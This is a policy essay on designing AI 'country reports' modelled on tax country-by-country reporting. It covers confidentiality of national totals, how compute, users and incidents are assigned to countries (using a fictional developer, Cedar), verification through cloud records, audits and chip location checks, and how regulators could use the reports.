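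Government contracts can justify hiding both addresses and totals. Suppose the developer reserves 0.3 of its 0.5 billion TPP in country D for D's army. Reporting the full 0.5 conceals this fairly well, because readers can't see how the developer divides it. Leaving the military chips out of row D could reveal more. The row would show 0.2, but if the worldwide total stayed at 9.0, the rows would add up to only 8.7 and any reader could find the missing 0.3. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the chips from the worldwide total too.

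Publishing site addresses doesn't affect user privacy, and publishing country totals rarely does, because nobody can identify a person from a count of 60 million users. Very small numbers are riskier. If a government has banned a chatbot, the police would learn from a count of 40 users that there are people to look for. Incident counts can also expose people. If a small country's row shows one serious incident and its newspapers have reported one death linked to a chatbot, readers may connect the two and identify the victim, rightly or wrongly.

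### When two developers share a total

A government could try to protect developers by publishing only the national total of their figures. This fails if there are only two developers. Suppose one has 2.5 billion TPP in the country and the other has 0.4 billion. The government publishes 2.9 billion, and each developer can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

Adding a third developer may do little to hide the largest one's figure. If the third has 0.1 billion, the total is 3.0 billion. The developer with 0.4 billion can subtract its own figure and work out that the largest has at most 2.6 billion, which is only 4% above the actual figure.

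Statistical offices have a standard test for this, called the p% rule. A total is unsafe to publish if:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

Here T is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ is the second largest, and p is the margin of error, in percent, the office wants to guarantee. With p at 10, the left side is 3.0 − 2.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the right side is 0.25, so the total is unsafe. The smaller developers would need at least 0.25 billion between them to make it safe. With only two developers, the left side is always zero, so no total is safe.

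A total that passes a confidentiality check can still reveal a single developer's figures. Two developers could pool their figures to work out a third's, and a cloud company that rents chips to several developers already has some of the information needed to do the same.

The OECD's tax totals cover more than 9,400 groups, so confidentiality is manageable there, although some countries' figures still need protection. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so most national totals outside the United States and perhaps a few other countries would probably fail the confidentiality test.

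### Blanks, ranges and delays

The simplest remedy is suppression, which means leaving the unsafe figure blank. But if the regional total is 12.0 billion TPP and the other countries add up to 9.1 billion, a reader can recover the missing 2.9 billion. The statistical office then has to blank out a second country's figure, even if that figure was safe. For frontier AI, suppression could leave a table with little in it except the United States.

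Publishing ranges keeps more of the table. If the government publishes "2.5 to 5 billion" instead of 2.9 billion, the developer with 0.4 billion can work out only that the other has between 2.1 and 4.6 billion. But ranges can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. A country could go from 2.6 to 4.9 billion and stay in the same range, while one that went from 2.4 to 2.6 billion would move to a higher range. Ranges are also of little use for checking a precise limit, such as the 7% cap in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

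Delaying disclosure protects best against rivals. After a year, the developer has usually released the model it was training, so the exact figure reveals little to them. But the figure is less useful to a government that has to decide now. If a developer doubles its compute every year, last year's figure is half the current one. Delay does almost nothing for physical security, because the building will still be in the same place.

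A government could combine the last two methods by publishing a range at first and the exact figure a year later.

### Secrecy in existing AI laws

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already contain secrecy rules, which differ more in who may see the information than in what they protect.

| | EU AI Act, Article 78 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main interests protected | Trade secrets, source code, investigations, public and national security | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security |
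| What the public sees | The article itself requires no publication | Developers' safety documents, with redactions; from 2027, a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
| Storage | Authorities must delete data they no longer need | Developers must keep the unredacted documents for five years |
| Sharing with foreign governments | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement | Not among the listed recipients of incident reports |

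Article 78 may provide a legal route for sharing AI country reports outside the EU, though countries without a confidentiality agreement would be left out, much as in tax. The deletion rule is a harder problem. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete them once they are no longer needed, but an AI country report is most useful when a regulator can compare it with earlier ones. The law creating the reports would therefore have to set how long authorities may keep them.

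SB 53 lets developers redact their own documents, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it. This resembles the EU's safeguard clause but has no five-year limit, so a redaction can be permanent. The yearly incident summary may also be less anonymous than it sounds. If only five developers are large enough to be plausible victims and the summary mentions one theft of model weights, four of them know that it didn't happen to them, and the press will probably try to guess which developer it was.

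### Three tiers of access

A government could give different readers different versions of the same report, rather than keeping it fully secret or publishing all of it. The hypothetical scheme below gives partner governments less than the specimen report, which would have sent them the whole table.

| Reader | Compute | Monthly users | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator in the developer's home country | Exact, with site addresses on request | Exact | Exact, with the underlying notices |
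| Governments of partner countries | Exact for their own country; ranges for others | Exact | Exact for their own country; worldwide total |
| Vetted researchers | Exact after one year, without addresses | Exact | Exact, without details of victims |
| Public | Ranges after one year | Rounded to the nearest million | Yearly counts, with small countries combined |

The main argument against giving one regulator everything is that a single leak could expose it all. Tax authorities keep secrets better than most organisations, but a contractor for the US Internal Revenue Service leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans. A court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2024, long after newspapers had published the figures. The home government might also use the reports for its own ends, such as helping a favoured developer. Keeping site addresses with the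 developer until the regulator needs them would reduce the danger from leaks, but not the danger of government misuse.

Each partner government that receives the data is another place they could leak from. Strict entry tests would reduce that risk, but experience with tax suggests they would also exclude many of the countries with the least information. Country C, with 60 million users and two unreported incidents, could fail a test of its computer systems and receive none of the data. One answer is to give every government its own row without a test, since the row describes what happened in that government's territory. But a repressive government might use even that row to crack down on a service its citizens rely on.

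In tax, vetted researchers with access to confidential American and German data have produced some of the best evidence on country reports. But the government decides whom to admit, and could turn away researchers likely to embarrass it. Other researchers can't check the results without getting access themselves. A further difficulty in AI is that many of the people who understand the data best have worked for a frontier developer or may want to.

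Campaigners would complain that the public tier's year-old ranges are too vague to put pressure on a company, and developers would complain that rivals can still learn something from them. The campaigners have the better case on user numbers. European law already makes the largest online platforms publish how many users they have in each member state, and it is hard to see why the developer of a chatbot with 60 million users in a country should be allowed to keep that number secret.

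## How would compute, deployments and incidents be assigned to countries?

An AI country report would be most useful if it counted compute where the chips are, users where they are, and incidents where people were harmed. Assigning these by the company's address or by who pays its bills would be easier, because the company already knows both, but it can leave a country's row empty even when millions of its citizens use the model. Without a clear rule, two companies can also report the same chips.

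### One developer, five countries

Cedar is a fictional American developer. It owns 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in the United States, which it uses to answer customers' questions. It also rents 100,000 older H100s in the United Arab Emirates, where it is training its next model. Those chips belong to Harbour, an American cloud company that builds frontier models of its own.

Cedar serves 40 million monthly users in the United States and 5 million in Germany, all from its American chips. Another 30 million people in India use its model through Straits, a reseller registered in Singapore that runs the model on 20,000 H100s of its own. One of Straits's Indian customers sells software that calculates doses of medicine. In March the model gets some doses wrong, and 12 patients in Germany are injured.

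Cedar could fill in its report using either physical facts or legal ones, such as who owns the chips and where customers have their registered address. Compute is in billions of TPP and users in millions.

| Country | Legal: compute owned | Legal: users by customer's address | Legal: incidents by developer's base | Physical: compute used | Physical: users by location | Physical: incidents by place of harm |
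|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.0 | 40 | 1 | 2.0 | 40 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Whole group | 2.0 | 75 | 1 | 3.6 | 75 | 1 |

Everything in the legal version is true. Cedar owns no chips in the Emirates, and its customer for the Indian business is in Singapore. But the Emirati and Indian governments would conclude that Cedar does nothing in their countries, and the German government would not learn of the injuries. The legal version would also show little more than half of the group's compute.

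### Choosing a unit for compute

Cedar could measure its compute in chips, capacity, energy or operations performed, and the share it reported for the Emirates would depend on which unit it chose.

| Measure | United States | Emirates | Emirates' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 50,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Chips owned or rented | 50,000 | 100,000 | 67% |
| Capacity (billion TPP) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 44% |
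| Energy in six months (gigawatt-hours) | 458 | 636 | 58% |
| Operations in six months (× 10^26) | 2.0 | 6.2 | 76% |

The capacity and energy rows use specifications from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A GB200 can do about 2.53 times as much work as an H100, but needs only 2,090 watts to the H100's 1,453, including its share of the server. The energy row assumes that every chip draws full power all the time. For operations, suppose the training chips in the Emirates run at 40% of their top speed, and the American chips, which often have to wait for the next question, run at 10%. The Emirati figure is then:

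100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 15.77 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^26

Ownership is the worst of these measures, because some of the largest developers own very few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. Under an ownership rule, both companies could report almost no compute.

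Energy has the advantage that data centres already meter it, but the figure depends on where the meter is. Cedar's cluster in the Emirates needs 145 megawatts for its computers. Cooling and other overheads typically multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7, so a meter for the whole site could read between 160 and 247 megawatts. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI had to guess whether that included cooling, and put the chance that it didn't at 90%.

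Capacity and operations would both be worth reporting. A government can use capacity figures to see what its country hosts, and inspectors can check those figures by looking at the chips. Operations measure what the developer did with the chips, and legal thresholds for training are already set in operations.

Capacity should be reported as an average over the six months rather than a figure for the last day. If Cedar rented the cluster from January to March and then gave it back, a count on 30 June would show nothing, while the average would show 50,000 chips. The records needed to calculate the average should exist, since cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, these companies can convert chip-hours into total operations.

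### Two companies reporting the same chips

Suppose Harbour owns 160,000 H100s in the Emirates, uses 60,000 for its own models and rents the other 100,000 to Cedar. Both companies are frontier developers, so both must file. If Harbour reports the chips it owns and Cedar reports the chips it uses, the Emirati authority will add up the two tables and get 260,000 chips, which overstates the country's frontier compute by more than 60%.

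Real developers have similar arrangements. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, rents chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It also leases about 110,000 chips to Google, according to *SpaceX*, an article in the newsletter robonomics. Google rents computing power to Anthropic too. If Google ever rented some of SpaceX's chips to Anthropic, three developers could report the same chips.

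Epoch AI avoids the problem by keeping two datasets. The dataset of owners assigns rented chips to the cloud company, and the dataset of users assigns them to the developer. Each is consistent by itself, but adding them together would count most of OpenAI's chips twice.

A country report needs both facts in one table, and a simple formula can combine them:

chips used = chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented to others

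| Chips in the Emirates | Owned | Rented from others | Rented to others | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 160,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Cedar | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Both | 160,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |

Authorities would add up only the last column. Each rental between two developers is added once and subtracted once, so the total stays correct however many companies the chips pass through. If Harbour rented the chips to a bank instead, they would drop out of the total, as they should in a report on frontier developers.

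Harbour and Cedar should also have to name each other in their reports. If Harbour reports renting 100,000 chips to Cedar, but Cedar reports renting only 70,000 from Harbour, the authority knows at least one of them is wrong. Tax authorities had no such way to trace the dividends that inflated profits in the early country reports.

The formula leaves out the 20,000 chips in Singapore, because Cedar neither owns nor rents them. Developers account differently for models hosted by cloud companies. When Amazon or Google hosts Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing power and records all the revenue. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to host its models, and before 2026 it recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and thinks this choice may change its estimates by 10–25%.

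A regulator shouldn't let the answer depend on a contract's wording. Cedar can't choose to train models on Straits's chips, so they don't belong in its main total, but they show how much computing its users need. A separate line for chips that other companies use to run Cedar's models would show 0.3 billion TPP in Singapore.

### What counts as training

Cedar has to file only if it has trained a model above the legal compute threshold, so it has a reason to count as little training as possible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for making undercounting harder. The main one is to count everything technical that goes into developing a model, including data preparation and versions the developer later discards.

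Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, as in California, and Cedar's work in the Emirates breaks down as follows.

| Work on the cluster in six months | Operations (× 10^26) |
|---|---|
| Final training run | 0.8 |
| Training a "teacher" model, whose answers Cedar used to train the final one | 0.9 |
| Experiments and abandoned versions | 4.2 |
| Tests solely to reduce risks to society | 0.3 |
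| Total | 6.2 |

If only the final run counts, the new model is below the threshold, but under the principles its compute is 5.9 × 10^26, far above the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported a cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model but did not include the cost of the teacher model. The loophole could be very large, because final runs can be a small part of a developer's compute use. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments.

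The broad count is also difficult to apply, because some of Cedar's experiments may have been basic research that will help five future models or none. Casper and colleagues accept that there will be grey areas. They propose an itemised report that an auditor can check, in which the developer justifies whatever it estimates or leaves out.

They would let Cedar exclude two things:

- Cedar may leave out models and data that others have released for free, since it often can't find out how much compute went into them. But if Cedar itself released a half-finished model within, say, the previous six months and then built on it, regulators may want to count that work.
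- Cedar may leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that it has no reason to do less safety testing.

The other principles allow reasonable estimates, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and require regular updates. The cost threshold would cover a developer that replaces computing with expensive human-written data. Companies in a formal partnership count as one developer, so Cedar and Harbour could not stay below the threshold by each doing half of a joint project.

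These principles are for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, and they need some changes for a country report. The exemption for safety tests makes sense for the threshold but not for the Emirates row, since the tests occupy the chips just as much as any other work. The principles also don't cover training in several countries. The natural rule is to count the operations performed by each country's chips in that country's row, and to apply the threshold to the total across countries. If the threshold applied to each country separately, Cedar could avoid filing by splitting one training run between the United States and the Emirates.

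### Finding the users

Cedar's 75 million users can end up in quite different rows.

| Rule (users in millions) | United States | Singapore | India | Germany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the servers are | 45 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Customer's registered address | 40 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
| Where the user is | 40 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 75 |
| Only users Cedar can see | 40 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 |

The Indian government needs the third rule, because it wants to know how many people in India would lose the service or suffer from a fault in it. But Cedar can't apply that rule alone, since only Straits knows where its users are. Resellers can account for a considerable part of a developer's business. Epoch AI estimates that 20–25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models in 2025 came through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. The usage data in Anthropic (2026) come only from the company's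 own app and developer service, so they exclude those customers.

The law could require developers to get user numbers by country from their resellers. This should work better than the EU's tax rule, under which Romanian subsidiaries had to ask their American parents for data and often got nothing. Straits can't sell Cedar's model without a licence, so Cedar can make the user numbers a condition of the contract. The column would count accounts rather than people, because some people will use the model both directly and through a reseller, and nobody can remove these duplicates without comparing customer lists.

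Virtual private networks (VPNs) also cause errors, because they route a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. Someone in Mumbai can appear to be in Amsterdam. This can greatly distort the figures for a small country. In Anthropic's published data, the Seychelles had many times the use expected for its population, plausibly because of VPN traffic. Developers can compare a user's apparent location with the country of their payment card or phone number. If the two conflict, the developer should count the user in a separate row for unknown locations. This also protects people who use an AI service that their government has banned.

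Anthropic reports that India's share of conversations in its consumer app had fallen from 7.2% to 5.8% in a sample from November 2025. The number of Indian users may well have grown, since a share also falls when other countries grow faster. The report should therefore contain absolute numbers. It should also count requests, because one programmer can have dozens of AI agents working all night and still count as a single user.

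A model that only the developer's staff use may matter to a country where it has no users. Suppose engineers in California are testing an unreleased model that runs on the cluster in the Emirates. The model belongs in the American row if it is assigned by user location, but a thief might well steal its weights from the cluster, so the Emirati government also has a reason to know about it. The model could appear in both rows but count only once in the worldwide total.

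If Cedar also lets people download a model, Cedar can't see who uses it. Download figures are a poor substitute, because one company might download the model once and serve ten million customers, while another's software downloads it every night for a single team. The report should list the model as available worldwide and mark the number of users as "unknown", because a zero would be misleading. Large cloud companies host downloadable models for their customers, and their figures could provide a minimum number of users.

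### Where an incident belongs

The wrong doses could put an incident in any of three rows.

| Rule | Row with the incident | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is based | United States | Nearly every incident at an American developer goes into the same row |
| Where the model ran | Singapore | Depends on which data centre happened to handle the request |
| Where people came to harm | Germany | Some incidents harm nobody, or harm people in many countries |

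Assigning an incident to the country where the harm occurred is the best main rule, and the EU already uses a similar one for high-risk systems. None of the three rules would assign the incident to India, although the company that sold the dosing software is there and an Indian regulator may be able to make it fix the fault. The confidential version of the report could therefore also name the countries of the developer, the servers and the company that sold the product. If an incident could have harmed people but didn't, or if someone steals a model's weights, the country where the model ran is a sensible substitute.

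Companies also need to know what counts as one incident. Cedar could count one fault, two affected hospitals or 12 injured patients. The safest approach is to give each fault or attack a single reference number and report the number of people harmed separately. If three of the patients had been in Austria, Germany's row would show one incident with nine people harmed, and Austria's would show one incident with three. The worldwide total would still be one incident with 12 people harmed, so the form would have to explain why the countries' incident counts add up to more than the total.

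### When a higher count is good news

The number of reported incidents depends partly on how hard a company looks for them. Suppose Cedar's models cause 40 serious incidents in the first half of the year, and Cedar finds 10% of them. In the second half they cause 20, and Cedar, having hired more investigators, finds 40%. The report shows a rise from 4 to 8, even though the real number halved. A journalist or a minister could easily conclude that Cedar's models had become more dangerous, and Cedar would have had better headlines if it hadn't hired the extra investigators.

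Dates can mislead in the same way. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July 2026 went back as far as April. If companies report incidents by date of discovery, a thorough search looks like a sudden rise in incidents. They should use the date the incident happened and correct earlier reports when they find something new.

Dividing incident counts by a denominator helps if the denominator suits the question. Comparing the risk in Germany with the risk in India requires knowing how much people use the model in each country, and the number of requests is probably the best measure of that. Usage figures don't correct for uneven detection, which requires knowing how many records the company examined.

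Even then, incident rates are comparable only if the records are of the same kind. Anthropic's July search found about 2 incidents per 100,000 test runs. Its later, wider search covered 481 million transcripts and brought the total to four, or less than 0.001 per 100,000. The rate fell mostly because the records differed. The first search covered cybersecurity tests, in which the models were supposed to carry out attacks, while the second presumably included a lot of harmless material.

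It would be fairer to have each developer review a random sample of, say, a million ordinary requests every six months, always by the same method. That would work for common faults, but the most serious incidents are so rare that the sample might contain none. For those, deaths and hospital admissions are probably the most reliable measure, because people tend to notice them whether or not the developer is looking, although somebody still has to realise that a model was involved.

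### Checking the figures

Governments mostly have to rely on developers' own reports of how much compute they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

#### Cloud companies' records

Harbour's bills are the easiest place to start, because Harbour wants payment for every chip-hour and has no obvious reason to understate Cedar's use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already have most of the data needed to tell, without reading a customer's code, how much compute the customer used and whether it was for large-scale training or inference. This information covers most of what the compute columns require.

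Telling training from other work is less certain. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Software that accurate can still produce more false flags than correct ones. If 20 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it will correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. This matters less for one enormous tenant like Cedar, because Harbour could ask it directly. But nobody has systematically tested how well the software works against a customer who disguises training.

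Each cloud company also sees only the work done on its own machines, and a developer can spread its work over several cloud companies or use its own chips. Some companies, such as SpaceX, both rent out computing power and develop AI. Their records can't serve as an independent check on their reports, because the same company produces both.

More than one government may be able to demand the records. The Emirates can claim authority over Harbour's data centre because of where it is, and the United States because Harbour is American. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) show how often this might happen in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which uses public information on 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, accounting for 48% of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27%,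 accounting for 56% of investment.

Investment is only a rough guide to computing power. Richardson and colleagues also couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects, so the true American share could be higher. Their data end in 2024, before much of the recent construction. Still, the US government could probably check a large part of the world's AI compute through American operators. The host governments would have a claim to the same records but might struggle to enforce it against a foreign company.

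#### Audits

An auditor can visit the cluster and compare the chips with Harbour's list. If 5% of the racks on the list don't exist, a random check of 60 racks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But Cedar and Harbour are more likely to understate their chips than to invent some, and checking racks from the list can't reveal chips that aren't on it, so the auditor also has to pick racks on the floor and look for them on the list. Neither check would find chips in a building that nobody disclosed.

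Ansari considers inspections possible with today's methods but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Electricity meters run continuously, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, also recommends protection for whistleblowers. An employee may be able to reveal a hidden cluster that repeated inspections of the declared one would miss.

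The same brief describes a scheme in which developers notify a government before a large training run, and cloud companies check the notification before providing the chips. The authority could then compare the later report with a record made before the run.

#### Chip sales

Sales figures can show whether developers' worldwide totals are plausible, but they are a poor guide to which countries the compute is in. Nvidia used to report revenue by customers' billing location. In late 2025 it switched to the location of customers' headquarters and recalculated earlier years. The old figures in the table come from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* and the new ones from Nvidia's *Segment Information*.

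| Nvidia's revenue, fiscal year 2025 ($ billion) | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | No separate figure |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Everywhere else | 7.9 | 4.4, including Singapore |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

Singapore fell from second place to a figure below $4.4 billion, and China's figure rose by almost half, even though no chips moved. According to a passage from Nvidia's accounts quoted by Wccftech, customers centralise their invoices in Singapore, but the products almost always go elsewhere.

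The new method doesn't show where the chips are either. Nvidia estimates that in fiscal year 2026, 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Many of the Taiwanese companies presumably assemble servers for others. Chips can also go into operation weeks or months after delivery, so a developer's figures could differ from the sales figures for innocent reasons.

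#### Checks built into the chips

It is easier to verify where a chip is than what it is being used for. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away, given the round trip. A slower reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough, that they would cost less than $1 million in total over several years, and that existing H100s could probably be checked this way.

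This would confirm that Harbour's chips are in or near the Emirates, but not that Cedar is using them. *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly warns that developers can get around location checks by renting chips in another country.

Counting a chip's operations is harder. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a cheating owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Some experts consulted for *Verification of Frontier AI* think it is impossible to make hardware checks that rival governments could trust. An AI country report would therefore have to rely mainly on cloud records and audits for its first several years.

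Even good checks would cover only the companies that file reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can rule out secret, dangerous AI development only if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. Reports from a handful of frontier developers can't provide that accounting because they leave out everyone else's chips.

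### A minimum set of definitions

The following definitions would be enough for Cedar, Harbour and Straits to produce consistent figures. The definitions would need more detail in law, and governments would still have to agree on the threshold for a serious incident.

| Term | Definition | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Average capacity over six months, in TPP, of chips the developer owns or rents, minus chips it rents to others | Where the chips are |
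| Compute run by others | Capacity that resellers and cloud companies use to run the developer's models; not part of the total | Where the chips are |
| Training | Operations for developing models, including experiments, teacher models and abandoned versions | Where the chips performed them |
| Inference | Operations for running finished models | Where the chips performed them |
| Monthly users | Accounts that used a model, directly or through a reseller, with the number of requests | Where the user was; a separate row if unclear |
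| Internal model | A model that only the developer's staff can use | Where it runs and where the staff are; once in the total |
| Downloadable model | A model that others can run without the developer | Worldwide; users "unknown", with a minimum from cloud companies |
| Serious incident | One fault or attack above the agreed threshold, with a reference number and the date it happened | Wherever people came to harm, or where the model ran if nobody did; once in the total |
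| Records reviewed | Number and type of records the developer searched for incidents | Where the users were, if known |

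## What could a regulator do with AI country reports?

A regulator could use AI country reports to check other records of where a developer's chips are, to see how much a country depends on foreign models, and to connect incidents in different countries. It would learn very little from the reports about how dangerous a model is. It would also lack a tax authority's main advantage, which is a law that determines what a company owes when its figures look wrong.

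### From a tax report to a tax bill

A tax inspector who sees a mismatch between profit and activity in a country report flags the company as a risk, audits it, and sends a bill if the audit finds unpaid tax. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017), a handbook for tax authorities, lists 19 warning signs. The software company's row for Country B shows at least four of them: high profit with little activity, low tax, a lot of revenue from within the group, and a trademark held far from the business that uses it.

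None of these signs is enough by itself. In many countries, software flags possible problems, and then an official looks for an innocent explanation, ideally by asking the company. If an audit follows, any extra tax must be based on evidence from outside the report. The US Internal Revenue Service tells its staff to follow similar steps. The reports also help inspectors leave low-risk companies alone.

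Even tax agencies often fail to use the information they receive or to collect the tax they propose. *Exchange of Information Capabilities Are Underutilized by the Internal Revenue Service* (2017), by TIGTA, which audits the IRS, found that the agency made too little use of information from other countries. TIGTA also looked at transfer pricing cases from 2012 to 2014 in which companies had appealed. The IRS had proposed adjustments of about $10.5 billion, but its own appeals office cut them by $8.5 billion, and the companies finally had to pay about $321 million, or 3% of the original figure. These cases predate country reports, so they show how hard it is to win a transfer pricing dispute, not how well the reports work.

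Some tax inspectors draw conclusions from the country table without doing an audit. A complaint published in Tax Notes said that authorities increasingly treat the table as proof of profit shifting, often because the company has given them little other information. An AI regulator that had only a country table would be tempted to do the same.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) rated eight American disclosure rules from other fields as highly effective (three), moderately effective (three) or ineffective (two). They argue that a rule works only if somebody uses the information to make a decision, and the company notices and responds as the government had hoped. They wrote about public disclosure, but the same test suits a confidential report that only a regulator reads.

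Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles worked well. Since 1997 restaurants have had to post a grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers see it as they decide where to eat. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hygiene scores improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Reports on medical errors in hospitals failed, partly because medical errors, like AI incidents, are hard to define and often go unnoticed by the people present.

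The closest parallel to the compute columns is a 1986 law that made American factories disclose how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released. Home buyers largely ignored the figures, but legislators and regulators used them to write stricter rules, and reported releases fell a lot. But pounds don't measure danger. Some companies switched to unlisted chemicals that might have been worse, and others merely changed how they estimated their releases. TPP has the same weakness, since a developer can reduce its total without making anything safer.

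Fung and colleagues also found that some disclosure works only alongside other rules. American banks must publish figures on their lending by race and neighbourhood. Community groups used these figures to press for fairer lending, but had little power on their own. Banks took the groups more seriously because regulators considered a bank's lending record when it wanted to merge. An AI country report would similarly need to feed into a decision about the developer, such as whether to approve an application to export chips or build a data centre.

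An existing AI reporting scheme shows the problem with collecting information before deciding who will use it. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the voluntary reports that the OECD collects under the G7's Hiroshima process. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had answered its 39 questions, in anything from 9 to 60 pages. Some described the whole company, while others mixed in details of particular models, so the answers were hard to compare. It was also unclear who was meant to read the reports. A table of figures would make the answers comparable, but it wouldn't settle who they are for. More generally, *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) looked at eighteen policies and concluded that disclosure rules are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive.

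### Testing the chain for AI

Tax inspectors look for countries where a company reports profit but has little or no activity. No rule requires AI chips and users to be in the same country, so an AI regulator would find it more useful to look for disagreements between two records of the same thing, such as a cloud company's and a developer's figures for the same rented chips.

Flags would be less useful in AI than in tax. A tax authority needs them because it can audit only a small share of the thousands of companies that file. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier regulation to concern only five to ten companies, so a regulator could question all of them every year. It might still use flags to decide which of a developer's countries to ask about, but it would have to guess which warning signs matter because, unlike a tax authority,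 it would have hardly any past audit results to compare them with.

An investigation requires legal powers, which depend on where the developer has staff and buildings. The authority in Country A can demand documents from the software company's local business. Country C, which has 60 million users but no data centre in the specimen table, can do little more than write to the developer, which may not answer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in its sample had the power to act on their findings.

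Limiting each regulator to risks in its own territory causes a deeper problem too. The OECD tells tax authorities to act only on risks to their own country. If a group has untaxed profit on an island, the authority in country A should not pursue it unless the business in A deals with that island or there is other evidence that profit is leaving A. This makes sense for tax, because A has no claim on profit earned elsewhere. But a model trained in country B could help criminals attack a power station in country C, even if the developer has no chips or users in C. Under the tax rule, C would ignore B's row in the report, though it mattered most. Tax authorities that spot a risk to another country may pass the information on, and an AI scheme would need to require regulators to do so.

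The last step, acting on what an investigation finds, is the weakest. Tax law sets a rate and gives the country a claim on profit earned there, but nobody owes anything for having 1.9 billion TPP of training compute in country B, and no formula converts that figure into a measure of danger. An AI investigation could end in a fine for false reporting, a refused export licence or an order to fix a fault, but each needs its own law.

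| Step | Tax | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | High profit with few employees | Two records of the same chips, users or incidents disagree |
| Flag | Picks a few companies out of thousands | Picks a few rows from perhaps ten companies |
| Investigation | The authority has powers over the local business | Strong powers where the developer or data centre is; weak where there are only users |
| Result | A tax bill set by law | A fine, licence decision or repair order, if another law allows it |

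### Finding missing chips and undeclared training

Suppose exporters' records show that Cedar, the fictional developer, received 40,000 H100s at a data centre in Malaysia. Cedar reports that it used an average of 25,000 there and rented none out. The other 15,000 may be broken or still in their boxes, or Cedar may have moved them to another country. Somebody may also have sold them to a buyer who couldn't get a licence. The regulator can ask for the serial numbers and send an inspector.

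Belfield proposes a more detailed version of this check. Auditors would receive continuous, anonymised reports on how customers use the largest data centres, and inspectors would later compare these with what they found on site. Auditors could test the reports by sending coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor would not learn what it is calculating. A country report would be a much cheaper but cruder check.

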